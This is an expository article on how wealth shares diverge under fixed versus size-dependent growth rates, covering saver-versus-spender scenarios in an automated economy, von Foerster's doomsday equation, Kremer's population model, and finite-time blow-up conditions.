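# Increasing returns to scale and finite-time takeover in wealth share dynamics

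## Shares, growth rates and returns to scale

When owners' wealth grows at different rates, their shares of the total change over time. Economists study this process for fortunes, firms, regions and countries. How the shares change depends mainly on whether a holding's growth rate is fixed or rises with its size. With fixed rates, the faster-growing holding gains share predictably. When rates rise with size, a small lead can become enormous, and in some models this happens in finite time. The usual name for an advantage of size is increasing returns to scale, a term with several meanings.

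Writers on artificial intelligence have recently applied wealth share dynamics to a new case. Suppose two owners have equal fortunes at a time when machines do practically all work. Each has AI systems that carry out its wishes faithfully and invest its money as well as anyone's. The saver reinvests its whole income, while the spender consumes half and reinvests half. If nobody steals anything, how long does it take for the spender's share of total wealth to become negligible?

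The assumption of faithful service sets aside the worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) that incremental improvements in AI could erode human influence over economies, cultures and states. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes in reply, gives a reason to look instead at the division among humans. It argues that economic power is more likely to end up with a few humans, because people who own capital will still own it when wages disappear, and AI can invest it for them. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) adds a related premise, that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain long-run influence, a human group of similar size could do something analogous and gain about as much. If so, two human owners with equally good AI should also be able to match each other's investments, so the saver and the spender earn the same return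 and differ only in what they do with it.

### Growth at fixed rates

An owner's *share* is its wealth (or output) divided by the total for all owners. The *size ratio*, R, is the leader's size divided by the follower's, and R0 is its starting value. With only two owners, the leader's share is R/(1 + R). A ratio of 2 therefore gives the leader two thirds of the total, and a ratio of 100 gives it about 99 percent, which is a reasonable threshold for dominance. The *reinvestment rate*, s, is the fraction of income that an owner adds to its wealth instead of consuming.

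If each unit of wealth yields an income of r a year, wealth grows at the rate g = s × r. When g is constant, growth is exponential and wealth doubles at regular intervals. The *doubling time* is 0.693/g, or roughly 70 divided by the percentage rate. Dividing one exponential by another gives

ln R(t) = ln R0 + (g1 − g2) × t,

where g1 and g2 are the growth rates of leader and follower. The logarithm of the size ratio climbs in a straight line, and the slope of the line is the difference between the two rates. Growth of 52 and 50 percent separates two owners no faster than growth of 5 and 3 percent.

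Suppose two owners start equal and grow at 5 and 3 percent a year, with continuous compounding. The ratio reaches 2 after 0.693/0.02, or about 35 years, and 100 after 4.605/0.02, or about 230 years. (Compounding once a year makes it 36 and 239.)

| Years | Leader has grown by a factor of | Follower has grown by a factor of | Size ratio | Follower's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
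| 35 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 2 | 33% |
| 115 | 316 | 32 | 10 | 9% |
| 230 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 1% |

Every further factor of ten takes another 115 years. At the end, the follower is a thousand times richer than at the start but owns one percent of the total, so an owner can fall behind in this sense and still be very rich in absolute terms.

When the rates are equal, the line is flat and an initial relative lead stays the same. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives an example in which American output is eight times British output. If both grow at the same exponential rate, American output stays eight times as large.

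With more than two owners, the growth rate of an owner's share equals the owner's own growth rate minus the wealth-weighted average for everyone. That average rises over time because the fastest growers hold a growing share of total wealth. If three owners start equal and grow at 1, 4 and 5 percent, the average begins at 3.3 percent, so the 4 percent owner gains share at first. After about 27 years the average passes 4 percent, and that owner's share then declines toward zero. An owner can therefore save a good deal and see its share rise for decades, yet still end up with almost none of the total wealth.

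### The saver and the spender

With a return of 10 percent, the saver's wealth grows at 10 percent a year and the spender's at 5 percent. The saver has twice as much as the spender after 14 years and 100 times as much after 92. With a return of 5 percent, it takes 184 years for the saver to have 100 times as much. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) expect interest rates in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5 percent, and they use 100 percent in one illustration. At that return, the spender's share of total wealth falls to one percent in nine years.

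The number of times the saver's wealth must double to reach a given lead over the spender doesn't depend on the rate of return. The spender grows at half the saver's rate, so when the saver has grown by a factor of G, the spender has grown by the square root of G, and the ratio between them is also the square root of G. After ten doublings, the spender's share is 3 percent. A ratio of 100 requires the saver to grow ten-thousandfold, which takes a little over 13 doublings, whether each takes fourteen years or one. Forethought tentatively estimates that physical capital will double in about a year soon after AGI (AI that can do all the cognitive work people do). If the saver's wealth doubles that fast, the ratio reaches 100 in roughly 13 years.

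If "half its income" means half of gross output, wear and obsolescence can make the spender's capital shrink. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, write the growth of self-replicating capital as sAK − dK, where s is the saving rate, K is the capital stock, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, and d is the fraction that wears out each year. The growth rate is therefore sA − d. Depreciation lowers both owners' growth rates by d, so the difference between them doesn't change. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate of 0.3 for d for graphics processors. With that value and an A of 0.5, the saver's capital grows at 20 percent a year while the spender's shrinks at 5 percent.

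All these figures are based on the assumption that a gap in reinvestment never closes, which is open to doubt. Trammell and Patel think income inequality would stabilize after full automation only if everyone had the same tax rate, saving rate and interest rate, and there were no shocks to wealth. Even then, they think it would stabilize at an extremely high level. If some people persistently save more, they pull ever further ahead. In today's economy, accumulating capital with a fixed number of workers counteracts this by lowering the return on capital and raising wages. Trammell and Patel expect this effect to disappear once machines can replace the workers.

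On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026, the economists Phil Trammell and Alex Imas disagreed about whether such savers persist. Trammell argued that a person whose appetite for capital never fades will save more than one whose appetite does, and will hold most of the wealth in the long run. Imas answered that people usually tire of having more, and that the great industrialists of the past ended up building libraries. He conceded that someone who wanted accumulation for its own sake would fit Trammell's story. In Trammell's account, no such person has taken over the economy yet because heirs squandered the money or foundations spent it.

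The historical point is much stronger when dominance takes 92 or 184 years than when it takes nine, because over the longer periods a fortune must pass through several owners, each of whom could spend it. Savers also don't have to be typical for the arithmetic to hold, since a single persistent saver is enough to raise the average growth rate.

The effect of impatience on wealth shares depends on how an owner spends as well as how much. Christiano suggested that actors who care more about the distant future may get a one-time advantage, without any change in the basic dynamics. That is correct if the impatient owner sets aside half its fortune for consumption and lets the other half compound. Once the first half is spent, the ratio of the patient owner's wealth to the impatient owner's settles at 2. If the impatient owner instead consumes half of each year's income, it falls further behind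 every year, and the ratio grows without limit.

### Three meanings of increasing returns

In production theory, increasing returns to scale means that output more than doubles when all inputs double. For example, a factory with twice the workers, machines and floor space might make 2.3 times as many goods. This property describes a technology at one point in time, and by itself it implies nothing about how fast anyone grows.

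In the study of fortunes, "increasing returns to scale" often means that the rate of return on wealth rises with wealth. Trammell and Patel describe Thomas Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned outsized returns between 1980 and 2010, which he attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. A fixed cost alone can produce this pattern. Suppose good advice costs a million dollars a year and earns 8 percent before the fee. A fortune of 20 million then nets 3 percent, one of 100 million nets 7 percent, and one of 10 billion nets 7.99 percent. Additional wealth raises the rate of return a lot for smaller fortunes but hardly at all for the largest, so growth approaches an ordinary exponential as fortunes get bigger.

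How wealth shares change depends on whether growth rates rise with size. Since g = s × r, a return that rises with size makes growth rise too only if the reinvestment rate does not fall enough to offset the higher return. Owners who consume a larger fraction of their income as they get richer may earn more on each dollar and grow no faster. Growth can also rise with size without increasing returns in the investments, if everyone earns the same return but richer owners save a larger fraction of their income, as they have tended to do historically.

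### From production to growth

Increasing returns in production turn into accelerating growth only when the inputs can themselves be accumulated. Let an owner's output be K^b, where K is its capital and b is a constant, and let it reinvest a fixed fraction s. Capital then increases by s × K^b a year. Dividing by K gives the growth rate:

g = s × K^(b − 1).

When b equals 1, the growth rate is s at every level of capital, so growth is exponential. When b is below 1, the growth rate falls as capital accumulates, and when b is above 1, it rises. If b is 1.1, for example, each doubling of capital raises the growth rate by 7 percent, and a thousandfold increase doubles it.

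Most production also needs an input that reinvestment cannot buy more of. Suppose output is K^0.4 × L^0.8, where K is capital and L is labour. Doubling both inputs multiplies output by 2.3, so production has increasing returns. But if the supply of labour is fixed, doubling capital multiplies output by only 1.3, and the growth rate of capital falls by a third despite the increasing returns. If machines do the work of labour, both inputs come from the same accumulating stock. With the same exponents, output is then proportional to K^1.2, and each doubling of that stock raises its growth rate by 15 percent.

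Trammell and Korinek note that capital accumulates along with output, while labour does not. In their simplest case, where machines substitute perfectly for workers and technology is fixed, b is effectively 1 and growth is exponential. For growth to accelerate, something else must improve as capital accumulates, and technology is the natural candidate. A fixed natural resource instead makes growth slow down, but only gradually while the resource's share of income is small. With a land share of 5 percent and fixed technology, b is about 0.95, and a thousandfold increase in capital lowers the growth rate by about 29 percent.

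### Whose size counts

The formula for K^b treats the owner as a sealed economy whose growth depends on its own capital and nobody else's. Real owners buy from one another, hire from the same pool and copy one another's inventions, and the size that speeds up an owner's growth may be the size of the whole economy. Two numbers keep the possibilities apart. The *own-size exponent*, ε, is the percentage rise in an actor's growth rate per one percent rise in its own size. The *aggregate exponent*, ψ, is the percentage rise in everyone's growth rate per one percent rise in the size of the whole economy. For an actor i with wealth W_i in an economy with total wealth W,

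g_i = c × s_i × W_i^ε × W^ψ,

where c is a constant common to all. Setting both exponents to zero gives back the exponential benchmark. The sealed owner of the previous paragraphs has ε = b − 1 and ψ = 0.

If two owners reinvest equally and one is twice the size of the other, then with ε at 0.1 and ψ at zero, the larger owner's growth rate is 7 percent higher (for example, 5.35 percent a year against 5). The size ratio R therefore rises, which increases the advantage to 26 percent when R is 10 and 58 percent when R is 100. With a constant positive ε, the equation's solution reaches infinity at a finite date, so the equation must stop holding before then. If ε is zero and ψ is 0.1, both growth rates double by the time the economy has grown a thousandfold, and the larger owner is still exactly twice the size of the smaller.

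A positive ψ matters when reinvestment rates differ. The saver's growth rate is still twice the spender's, and the ratio between their fortunes is still the square root of G, but each doubling takes less time than the one before. Aggregate increasing returns therefore speed up a separation that different saving rates make inevitable, but they don't separate owners who save at the same rate.

Much of the disagreement about runaway leads is about which exponent is positive. In Forethought's model, the larger of two isolated countries grows faster, but once countries trade extensively, growth depends on the size of the trading bloc. A technology adds to ε if its inventor keeps it secret and to ψ if everybody copies it.

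Growth in the world total alone cannot distinguish ε from ψ, since either exponent makes the total accelerate. Estimating ε requires comparing actors of different sizes in the same period. If ε is positive, larger actors should grow faster than smaller ones that reinvest at the same rate, whereas ψ alone predicts no difference. Michael Kremer made such a comparison in 1993 for societies cut off from one another's technology and found that those that began with more people went on to grow faster.

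## Hyperbolic growth of a single population or economy

Kremer's comparison of isolated societies belongs to a longer line of work on populations and economies that grow faster as they get larger. With only one actor, its own size is also the total, so ε and ψ have the same effect and ε can stand for their sum. If the growth rate rises as a power of size, x, then

dx/dt = a × x^(1+ε),

where a is a positive constant. Dividing both sides by x^(1+ε) and integrating from a starting size x0 at time zero gives

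(x0^(−ε) − x^(−ε)) / ε = a × t.

The initial growth rate, g0, is a × x0^ε. Substituting it and solving for x gives

x(t) = x0 × (1 − ε × g0 × t)^(−1/ε).

The expression in brackets shrinks steadily and hits zero, which makes x infinite, at the *blow-up time*

T = 1/(ε × g0).

At any time t before T, the growth rate is 1/(ε × (T − t)), so the current growth rate and ε determine the time remaining. If ε is 1 and growth is 2 percent a year, 50 years remain. Growing by a factor of G takes T × (1 − G^(−ε)) years. The table applies these formulas to an economy that starts out growing 2 percent a year.

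| ε | Blow-up time | First doubling takes | Ten doublings take | Growth rate after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 35 years | 347 years | 2% |
| 0.1 | 500 years | 33 years | 250 years | 4% |
| 0.5 | 100 years | 29 years | 97 years | 64% |
| 1 | 50 years | 25 years | 49.95 years | 2,048% |

With ε at 0.1, the economy grows a thousandfold in 250 years, while its growth rate only doubles. Half the time to blow-up has passed by then, but someone living through those centuries might reasonably think the growth was exponential and attribute the faster growth at the end to luck. With ε at 1, each doubling takes half the remaining time, so the first of the ten doublings takes 25 years and the other nine fit into the next 25.

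### The doomsday equation

The best-known fit of this equation to real data came from three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from the usual assumption in population biology, that growth slows as numbers rise because individuals compete for food and space. They thought humans might be an exception. People communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population might be better at overcoming natural hazards. They therefore let the growth rate rise as a power of population, and fitted the result to 24 published estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958:

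N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to an ε of about 1.01. The estimates deviate from the curve by roughly 7 percent. The year 2026.87 is Friday, 13 November 2026, and the fit put a margin of 5.5 years on either side of it.

That date has now passed. The formula gives more than 470 billion people for 1 July 2026. The United Nations projection in StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) is 8.3 billion for the same day, growing at 0.83 percent a year, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion. By January 2026, the curve was already biologically impossible, because it required world population to double in about five months, less than the length of a pregnancy.

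World population growth departed from the curve in the 1970s. In the data Kremer (1993) assembled in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, the population grew by 2.0 percent a year in the 1960s, when the curve implied 1.6 percent, and by 1.8 percent a year in the 1980s, when the curve implied 2.4 percent. In *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, Ortiz-Ospina (2026) dates the peak to 1963, at over 2 percent a year, and finds growth below 1 percent by 2020.

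Population stayed close to the curve for longer because fast growth in the 1960s had put it ahead. A list of follow-ups on the cyberneticist Stuart Umpleby's website includes a 1987 note in *Science* titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. The historian Alan MacEachern, cited in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), says population fell below the curve around 1993. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* puts it still ahead in 1994, a difference well within the error of the fit.

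Von Foerster and colleagues recommended cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. It is now slightly below half, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), though no government ran the worldwide control mechanism they had in mind.

### Kremer's model

Coalitions against nature are a vague reason for growth to accelerate. Kremer proposed a more definite one. An idea costs the same to invent however many people use it, and more people means more potential inventors. His model combines this with Thomas Malthus's assumption that population expands until income is back at subsistence. Output is

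Y = A × p^α × L^(1−α),

where A is the level of technology, p is population, L is land and α is a constant between 0 and 1. The quantity of land is fixed, so L can be set to 1. Income per person is then

y = A × p^(α−1),

which falls as more people share the land. Population grows when income is above a subsistence level y* and shrinks when income is below it. In the simplest version this adjustment is instantaneous, so income always equals y*, and the population that a given technology can support is

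p = (A/y*)^(1/(1−α)).

If α is two thirds, for example, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports 3 percent more people.

Each person has the same chance of inventing something, regardless of how many others there are. An invention improves technology by a percentage, so the growth rate of A is q × p, where q is research productivity per person. Taking logarithms of the equation for p and differentiating shows that population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Hence

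growth rate of p = q × p / (1−α).

The growth rate of population is proportional to population, which gives the hyperbolic equation with ε = 1. Its solution reaches infinity after 1/g0 years.

Ideas might get harder to find as technology advances, so Kremer also considers a version in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. With α at two thirds, the growth rate of population then rises as p^(2/3). Blow-up happens later, but it still happens because better technology keeps adding inventors. The result therefore depends on the Malthusian link from technology to population, for which there is independent evidence. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared countries between the years 1 and 1500 and found that better technology and more productive land were associated with denser populations but not noticeably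 richer ones.

Kremer tested the model by regressing the growth rate of world population on its level, over 37 periods from one million BC to 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with 0.52 percentage points more annual growth (standard error 0.03), and the intercept was almost exactly zero, as the model implies. If technology had advanced at a pace unrelated to population, the slope would have been zero and the intercept positive. The estimated slope, applied to the 1960 population of three billion, gives a blow-up in about 2023, within von Foerster's margin. When Kremer let the exponent vary, his estimates of ε ranged from 0.9 to 1.4, depending on the weighting and whether he included the years after 1960.

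Errors in the population figures are unlikely to have created Kremer's result. If an estimate is too low at the start of a period, growth over that period looks too high, so random errors should make small populations appear to grow fast, which is the opposite of what he found.

### Regions separated by rising seas

Kremer compared populations of different sizes by looking at regions that had lost contact with one another. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice caps flooded the land bridges that connected the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If the regions started with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more inventors and should have developed technology faster.

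By 1500 the technology of the five regions ranked in the order expected from their land area. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, with their cities, agriculture and calendars, and then by Australia, whose people were hunters and gatherers. Tasmania lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and even fire-making. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If land area had no effect on technology, the probability of this order would be 1 in 120.

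Kremer also calculated how densely populated each region should have been in 1500, after choosing the research constant to match the Old World.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | People per km² in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by construction) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

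Australia has over 100 times the land of Tasmania but a similar population density, while the Old World has 11 times the land of Australia and over 150 times its density. The model's hyperbolic growth fits this pattern, since size makes little difference early on and an enormous difference near the blow-up time. But the model gives the Americas only about a sixth of their actual density, and matching the Old World takes a growth coefficient six times that in Kremer's regression. Kremer suggests underestimates of the population in 10,000 BC as one cause, along with differences in land quality and the near-isolation of sub-Saharan Africa.

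The ranking is good evidence that isolated societies gain from size. It cannot establish the exponent, because there are only five cases and they also differed in climate, crops and animals. Tasmania also complicates the equation. Its people lost the ability to make bone tools, so a small enough population can apparently lose technology faster than it invents any.

### How the loop broke

The hyperbola depends on population keeping up with technology. In Kremer's model with a limit on how fast population can adjust, the number of inventors increases until technology improves faster than population can grow, and income per person rises above subsistence. At first the extra income means more births and fewer deaths, so population growth accelerates further. Beyond a certain income, people have fewer children. Kremer lists several reasons from the literature, including the higher value of parents'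 time and the growth of education. Further improvements in technology then raise incomes and lower population growth. This is the *demographic transition*, and it accounts for the 1963 peak in the population growth rate.

Technology keeps improving afterwards. If ideas get harder to find as technology advances, its growth rate settles at a multiple of the population growth rate, so the economy grows exponentially instead of hyperbolically. The feedback loop could return if the economy could again turn output into researchers, for example by building machines that do research. Estimates for automated research would indicate how strong that loop would be.

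### A smooth curve or separate jumps

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fits a hyperbolic model to the value of world output since 10,000 BC. Growth in the model is partly random, and shocks have lasting effects, so a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth. In nearly all the simulated futures, output becomes infinite in finite time, with a median date of 2047. Roodman treats this as a sign that long-run growth is unstable, and does not forecast infinite output.

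Ben Garfinkel objected in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that most of the figures for early periods are little better than guesses. He thought they fit separate jumps at the agricultural and industrial revolutions about as well as they fit a smooth acceleration. Hanson (2000) had already described world output as a succession of exponential modes (hunting, farming and industry), each growing far faster than the one before.

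The two descriptions draw on much the same evidence. From 10,000 BC onward, Hanson's series uses the same historical population estimates as Kremer's. For much of the past, Hanson's output figures are derived from population growth, using a statistical relation that the economist Brad DeLong found in data from roughly 1850 to 1950. The evidence for a curve in output is therefore partly the same as the evidence for a curve in population.

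Von Foerster's formula also fits less well further back. For 5000 BC it gives 28 million people, against 5 million in Kremer's series, although its figure of about 200,000 for a million years ago is not far from the series' 125,000. Kremer's tests for a break in the relationship are inconclusive. He finds little evidence of a break when he gives more weight to longer periods, but some versions of the tests show one at 200 BC or at 1800.

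There is strong evidence that growth accelerated greatly over the long run, whether smoothly or in jumps. The average growth rate rose from under 0.001 percent a year before 10,000 BC to 0.07 percent between the year 1 and 1600. The evidence for a particular blow-up date is much weaker. If growth came in jumps, past data don't imply any such date, because growth stays exponential until something new starts another jump.

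### Which growth equations blow up

Even perfect data would leave a difficulty, because growth can accelerate forever without reaching infinity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord works out when it does, with AI systems that help to design their successors as his main case. Let dx/dt = f(x), where f can be any function that stays positive. At size x, each further unit of growth takes 1/f(x) units of time. Adding these times up from the starting size to infinity gives the blow-up time:

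T = ∫ dx/f(x), from x0 to ∞.

If the integral is finite, x becomes infinite at time T. Otherwise, x keeps growing but stays finite at every date. With f(x) = a × x^(1+ε), the integral equals 1/(ε × g0), the same formula as before.

Ord's main example of the other possibility is dx/dt = x × log x. The growth rate, log x, rises without limit, so x grows faster than any exponential. But the integral is infinite, and the solution is x0 raised to the power e^t, a double exponential. Such an equation could arise if researchers benefit only weakly from one another's work, so that each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of the total number of researchers.

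Under a power law, each doubling of size raises the growth rate by a fixed percentage, while under x × log x it adds a fixed number of percentage points. The difference is hard to see over a limited range. For example, two economies might both start at 2 percent growth, the first following a power law with ε = 0.1 and the second adding 0.2 percentage points to its growth rate with each doubling. Both reach 4 percent growth after ten doublings, the first in 250 years and the second in 240. The first then blows up in year 500. By that year the second has doubled about 32 times and is growing at 8.5 percent, and it never blows up.

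Only a narrow range of these functions accelerate without reaching infinity in finite time. Raising the logarithm to any power above 1 makes the integral finite, so growth does reach infinity in finite time. Ord regards this range as little more than a curiosity unless one accounts for the time feedback takes.

### Feedback takes time

In a differential equation, every gain contributes to the next one immediately. Real feedback happens in rounds. A child must grow up before having children, and a factory must be finished before it can make parts for another. Ord calls the length of a round the *generation time*.

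Suppose dx/dt = x² and x starts at 1. In continuous time, x reaches infinity at time 1. If growth instead happens in rounds that each last one unit of time and add x² to x, the sequence is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, .... It grows very fast, but every term is finite and only finitely many rounds fit before any date, so x is finite at every date. The same holds for any rule that adds a finite amount per round, as long as the rounds have a positive minimum length.

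A quantity that grows in rounds can become infinite by a fixed date only if infinitely many rounds fit before that date, so their lengths must shrink toward zero fast enough to have a finite sum. Ord cites an example by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, in which computers design faster computers. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes half a year, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the lengths instead fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum is infinite and the quantity stays finite at every date, however much each round adds. When the sum is finite, adding the same amount in every round is enough to reach infinity.

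Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero. If they reach a minimum and each generation multiplies size by the same factor, growth becomes a fast exponential until physical limits or some other constraint slow it further. Doubling times are a poor guide to whether this will happen, because they can shrink toward zero even when generation times stay constant, if the gain per generation keeps increasing.

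A maximum growth rate also puts a limit on how long the hyperbolic equation can remain accurate. The growth rate rises as x^ε, so an economy that starts at g0 reaches a maximum rate gmax after

log2(gmax/g0) / ε

doublings. If it starts at 2 percent a year and cannot exceed 100 percent, it gets fewer than six accelerating doublings with ε at 1, and 56 with ε at 0.1. Stronger increasing returns bring the blow-up date closer, but they also use up the available acceleration in fewer doublings.

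So the equation can be useful even if its prediction of infinite size at time T is wrong. Ord points out that a hyperbola may fit over a very large range of sizes even if it fits for only a short time. Von Foerster's curve followed world population through about five doublings, from the first century to the early 1990s, and stopped fitting more than thirty years before T.

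## Two actors whose growth rates rise with their own size

Suppose two actors follow the same hyperbolic equation from different starting sizes. The leader has wealth x and the follower has wealth y. They reinvest equally, and they neither trade nor copy each other's technology, so each grows exactly as it would if the other did not exist:

dx/dt = a × x^(1+ε) and dy/dt = a × y^(1+ε).

Forethought plots the ε = 1 case for three national economies. The American and Chinese curves pass 1,000 trillion dollars within a century, while the British one stays near the bottom of the chart. Unless a source is named, the results below are calculated from the two equations and are not published estimates.

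### The constant difference

Rearranging the solution for a single actor gives

x^(−ε) = x0^(−ε) − ε × a × t.

The quantity x^(−ε) works like a countdown. It falls in a straight line and hits zero at the blow-up time. The follower's y^(−ε) starts higher, because y is smaller, and falls at the same speed. The difference between the two therefore never changes:

y^(−ε) − x^(−ε) = y0^(−ε) − x0^(−ε).

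Multiplying both sides by x^ε turns the left side into R^ε − 1, since R is x/y. With G for the factor by which the leader has grown, x/x0, the result is

R^ε − 1 = (R0^ε − 1) × G^ε.

The formula does not contain time or the constant a, so for a given ε and starting ratio, the size ratio depends only on how much the leader has grown. As ε approaches zero, the formula reduces to R = R0, the exponential result for equal growth rates.

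When ε = 1, the formula becomes R − 1 = (R0 − 1) × G, so the percentage lead grows in proportion to the leader's size. A lead of 10 percent becomes 20 percent when the leader has doubled in size, and 40 percent when it has doubled again.

At the leader's blow-up time, x^(−ε) is zero, so y^(−ε) equals the constant difference. That difference is positive, which means that y is still finite. By then the follower has grown by a factor of

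(1 − R0^(−ε))^(−1/ε).

If ε is 1 and the leader starts 10 percent ahead, the follower becomes 11 times as rich as it was at the start, but its share of the total goes to zero.

The leader's infinite size is an artefact of the equation, so we should check that what happens to the follower doesn't depend on it. *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* (Oliveira, 2018) studies a random process in which every quantity stays finite at every step. Balls arrive one at a time, and each lands in a bin with probability proportional to n^p, where n is the number of balls already in that bin. The exponent p corresponds to 1 + ε. If p is above 1, a single bin receives every later ball after some point.

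The proof resembles the two countdowns. Each bin has its own independent clock, on which the wait for the next ball averages 1/n^p when the bin holds n balls. When p exceeds 1, the expected waits add up to a finite total, so each bin would receive infinitely many balls by some finite time on its clock. One bin gets there first, when the other has only finitely many balls, and in the original process the slower bin never receives another. *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (2024) gives a general condition for monopoly. If F(j) is the strength of the feedback at size j, monopoly is certain when the sum of 1/F(j) over all sizes is finite, and otherwise it has probability zero. This sum is the whole-number counterpart of the integral that Ord uses to determine whether a growth equation blows up.

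### How much growth dominance takes

If the leader starts 10 percent ahead and ε = 1, dominance requires 99 = 0.1 × G, so G is 990, or about ten doublings. Dominance requires far more growth when increasing returns are weaker.

| ε | Leader's doublings until R = 2 | Leader's doublings until R = 100 | Follower's growth factor when the leader blows up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 10 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 6.2 | 15 | 460 |
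| 0.1 | 29 | 59 | 1.7 × 10^20 |

At ε = 0.1, the leader must grow by a factor of about 7 × 10^17, or slightly more than 59 doublings. A leader that began with one dollar would end up with about 1,800 times the world's stock of productive capital, which Forethought estimates at roughly 400 trillion dollars. An actor that is already a sizeable part of the economy would almost certainly reach a physical limit long before its sixtieth doubling, so the dominance that the equation predicts from a 10 percent lead would probably not occur in practice.

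A small exponent brings dominance much sooner when the actors start far apart. If the leader starts at ten times the follower's size, dominance at ε = 0.1 takes 12 doublings instead of 59. The chemist Günter von Kiedrowski and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry (2012) apply the same power law to bank accounts in *The monetary growth order*, and their figures show why. They raise an account's balance to the power p before calculating the interest. With p at 1.1 (ε = 0.1) and a nominal rate of 5 percent, an account of 1,000 euros grows at about 10 percent a year and one of 10 billion euros at 50 percent. Accounts of 1,000 and 1,100 euros grow at rates that differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

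### The lead measured in time

Suppose ε is 1 and the leader's growth rate starts at 69 percent a year, fast enough to double its wealth in a year if the rate stayed the same. If the leader starts with 10 percent more wealth than the other actor, it takes about 16 months to have twice as much and another 52 days to have 100 times as much. If its growth rate starts at 3 percent a year, the same two stages take 30 years and 3.3 years.

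In such a race, the leader's advantage grows slowly at first. Halfway to the blow-up time, the leader has doubled once and is only 20 percent ahead. It reaches twice the follower's size only after nine tenths of the time has passed. A follower watching the ratio for signs of danger would see most of the change in the last tenth of the period.

But that last tenth requires very fast growth. When the ratio reaches 100, a leader that started with a one-year doubling time is doubling every nine hours, and one that started at 3 percent a year is doubling every eight and a half days. Generation times probably have a minimum, as Ord argues, so growth may stop accelerating well before then.

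A maximum growth rate doesn't bring the ratio to a halt at once. Both actors travel along the same curve, with the follower a fixed length of time behind. In the examples above, the lag is 53 days for the faster pair and 3.3 years for the slower pair. It stays fixed under any rule that makes growth depend only on an actor's own size, including a rule under which growth accelerates to some top speed and then stays there. The leader reaches the top speed first and continues to pull away until the follower reaches it too. From then on, both grow at the same rate and the ratio is constant, at

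final R = 2^(lag / shortest doubling time).

Forethought uses this reasoning in a footnote. A country with 50 percent more output than another is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3 percent. If output eventually doubles every two years, those 14 years are seven doublings, which makes the leader 128 times as large. The leader reaches that ratio only after growing at the top speed for 14 years. On a curve with ε = 1, a leader that starts with 50 percent more output and 3 percent growth is only about 7 times the follower's size when the leader's doubling time first falls to two years.

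A final ratio of 100 requires between six and seven doublings within the lag. For the pair 53 days apart, the shortest doubling time must be about eight days or less. If the shortest doubling time is a month, the ratio stops at 3.3 and the follower keeps 23 percent of the total. For the pair 3.3 years apart, six months is short enough, because with a slower start the same 10 percent lead corresponds to a longer lag.

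The strength of increasing returns has little effect on this final ratio. If the leader starts at growth rate g, a 10 percent lead puts the follower 0.1/g years behind when ε is 1 and 0.096/g years behind when ε is 0.1. A lower ε does mean that the actors must grow more to reach the maximum growth rate, with ten times as many doublings needed at ε = 0.1 as at ε = 1. So when growth has a maximum rate, the final ratio depends mainly on the lag and that rate, provided the actors have room to grow until they reach it.

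### A rich consumer and a poorer saver

So far, both actors have reinvested the same fraction of their income. If the fractions differ, each actor i grows according to

dx_i/dt = c × s_i × x_i^(1+ε),

where s_i is its reinvestment rate. The countdowns now run at different speeds, because x^(−ε) falls at the rate ε × c × s.

In the first case, the saver and the spender start with equal wealth, and the spender consumes half its income. Under exponential growth, the saver needs just over 13 doublings of its wealth to reach a ratio of 100. With ε = 1, the ratio is (G + 1)/2, where G is the factor by which the saver's wealth has grown, so it needs only 7.6. If the initial doubling time is one year, the saver reaches that ratio in 17 months instead of 13 years. The spender has only doubled its wealth by the time the saver's equation blows up.

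When the spender starts out richer, the outcome can depend on ε. An actor's blow-up time is 1/(ε × g0), so the actor with the higher starting growth rate g0 blows up first. That rate is proportional to s × x^ε, so a spender who is twice as rich as the saver but reinvests half as large a share starts with 2^ε/2 times the saver's growth rate. If ε is below 1, the spender starts out growing more slowly than the saver, and the saver eventually wins. If ε is above 1, the spender grows faster from the beginning and the saver never catches up.

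At ε = 1 they tie. Their growth rates start equal and stay equal as they rise, so the rich consumer remains exactly twice as wealthy. Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry give the ratio in a tie as 1, but that is correct only for actors that start at the same size. Even a slight change in either reinvestment rate breaks the tie and sends the ratio toward zero or infinity.

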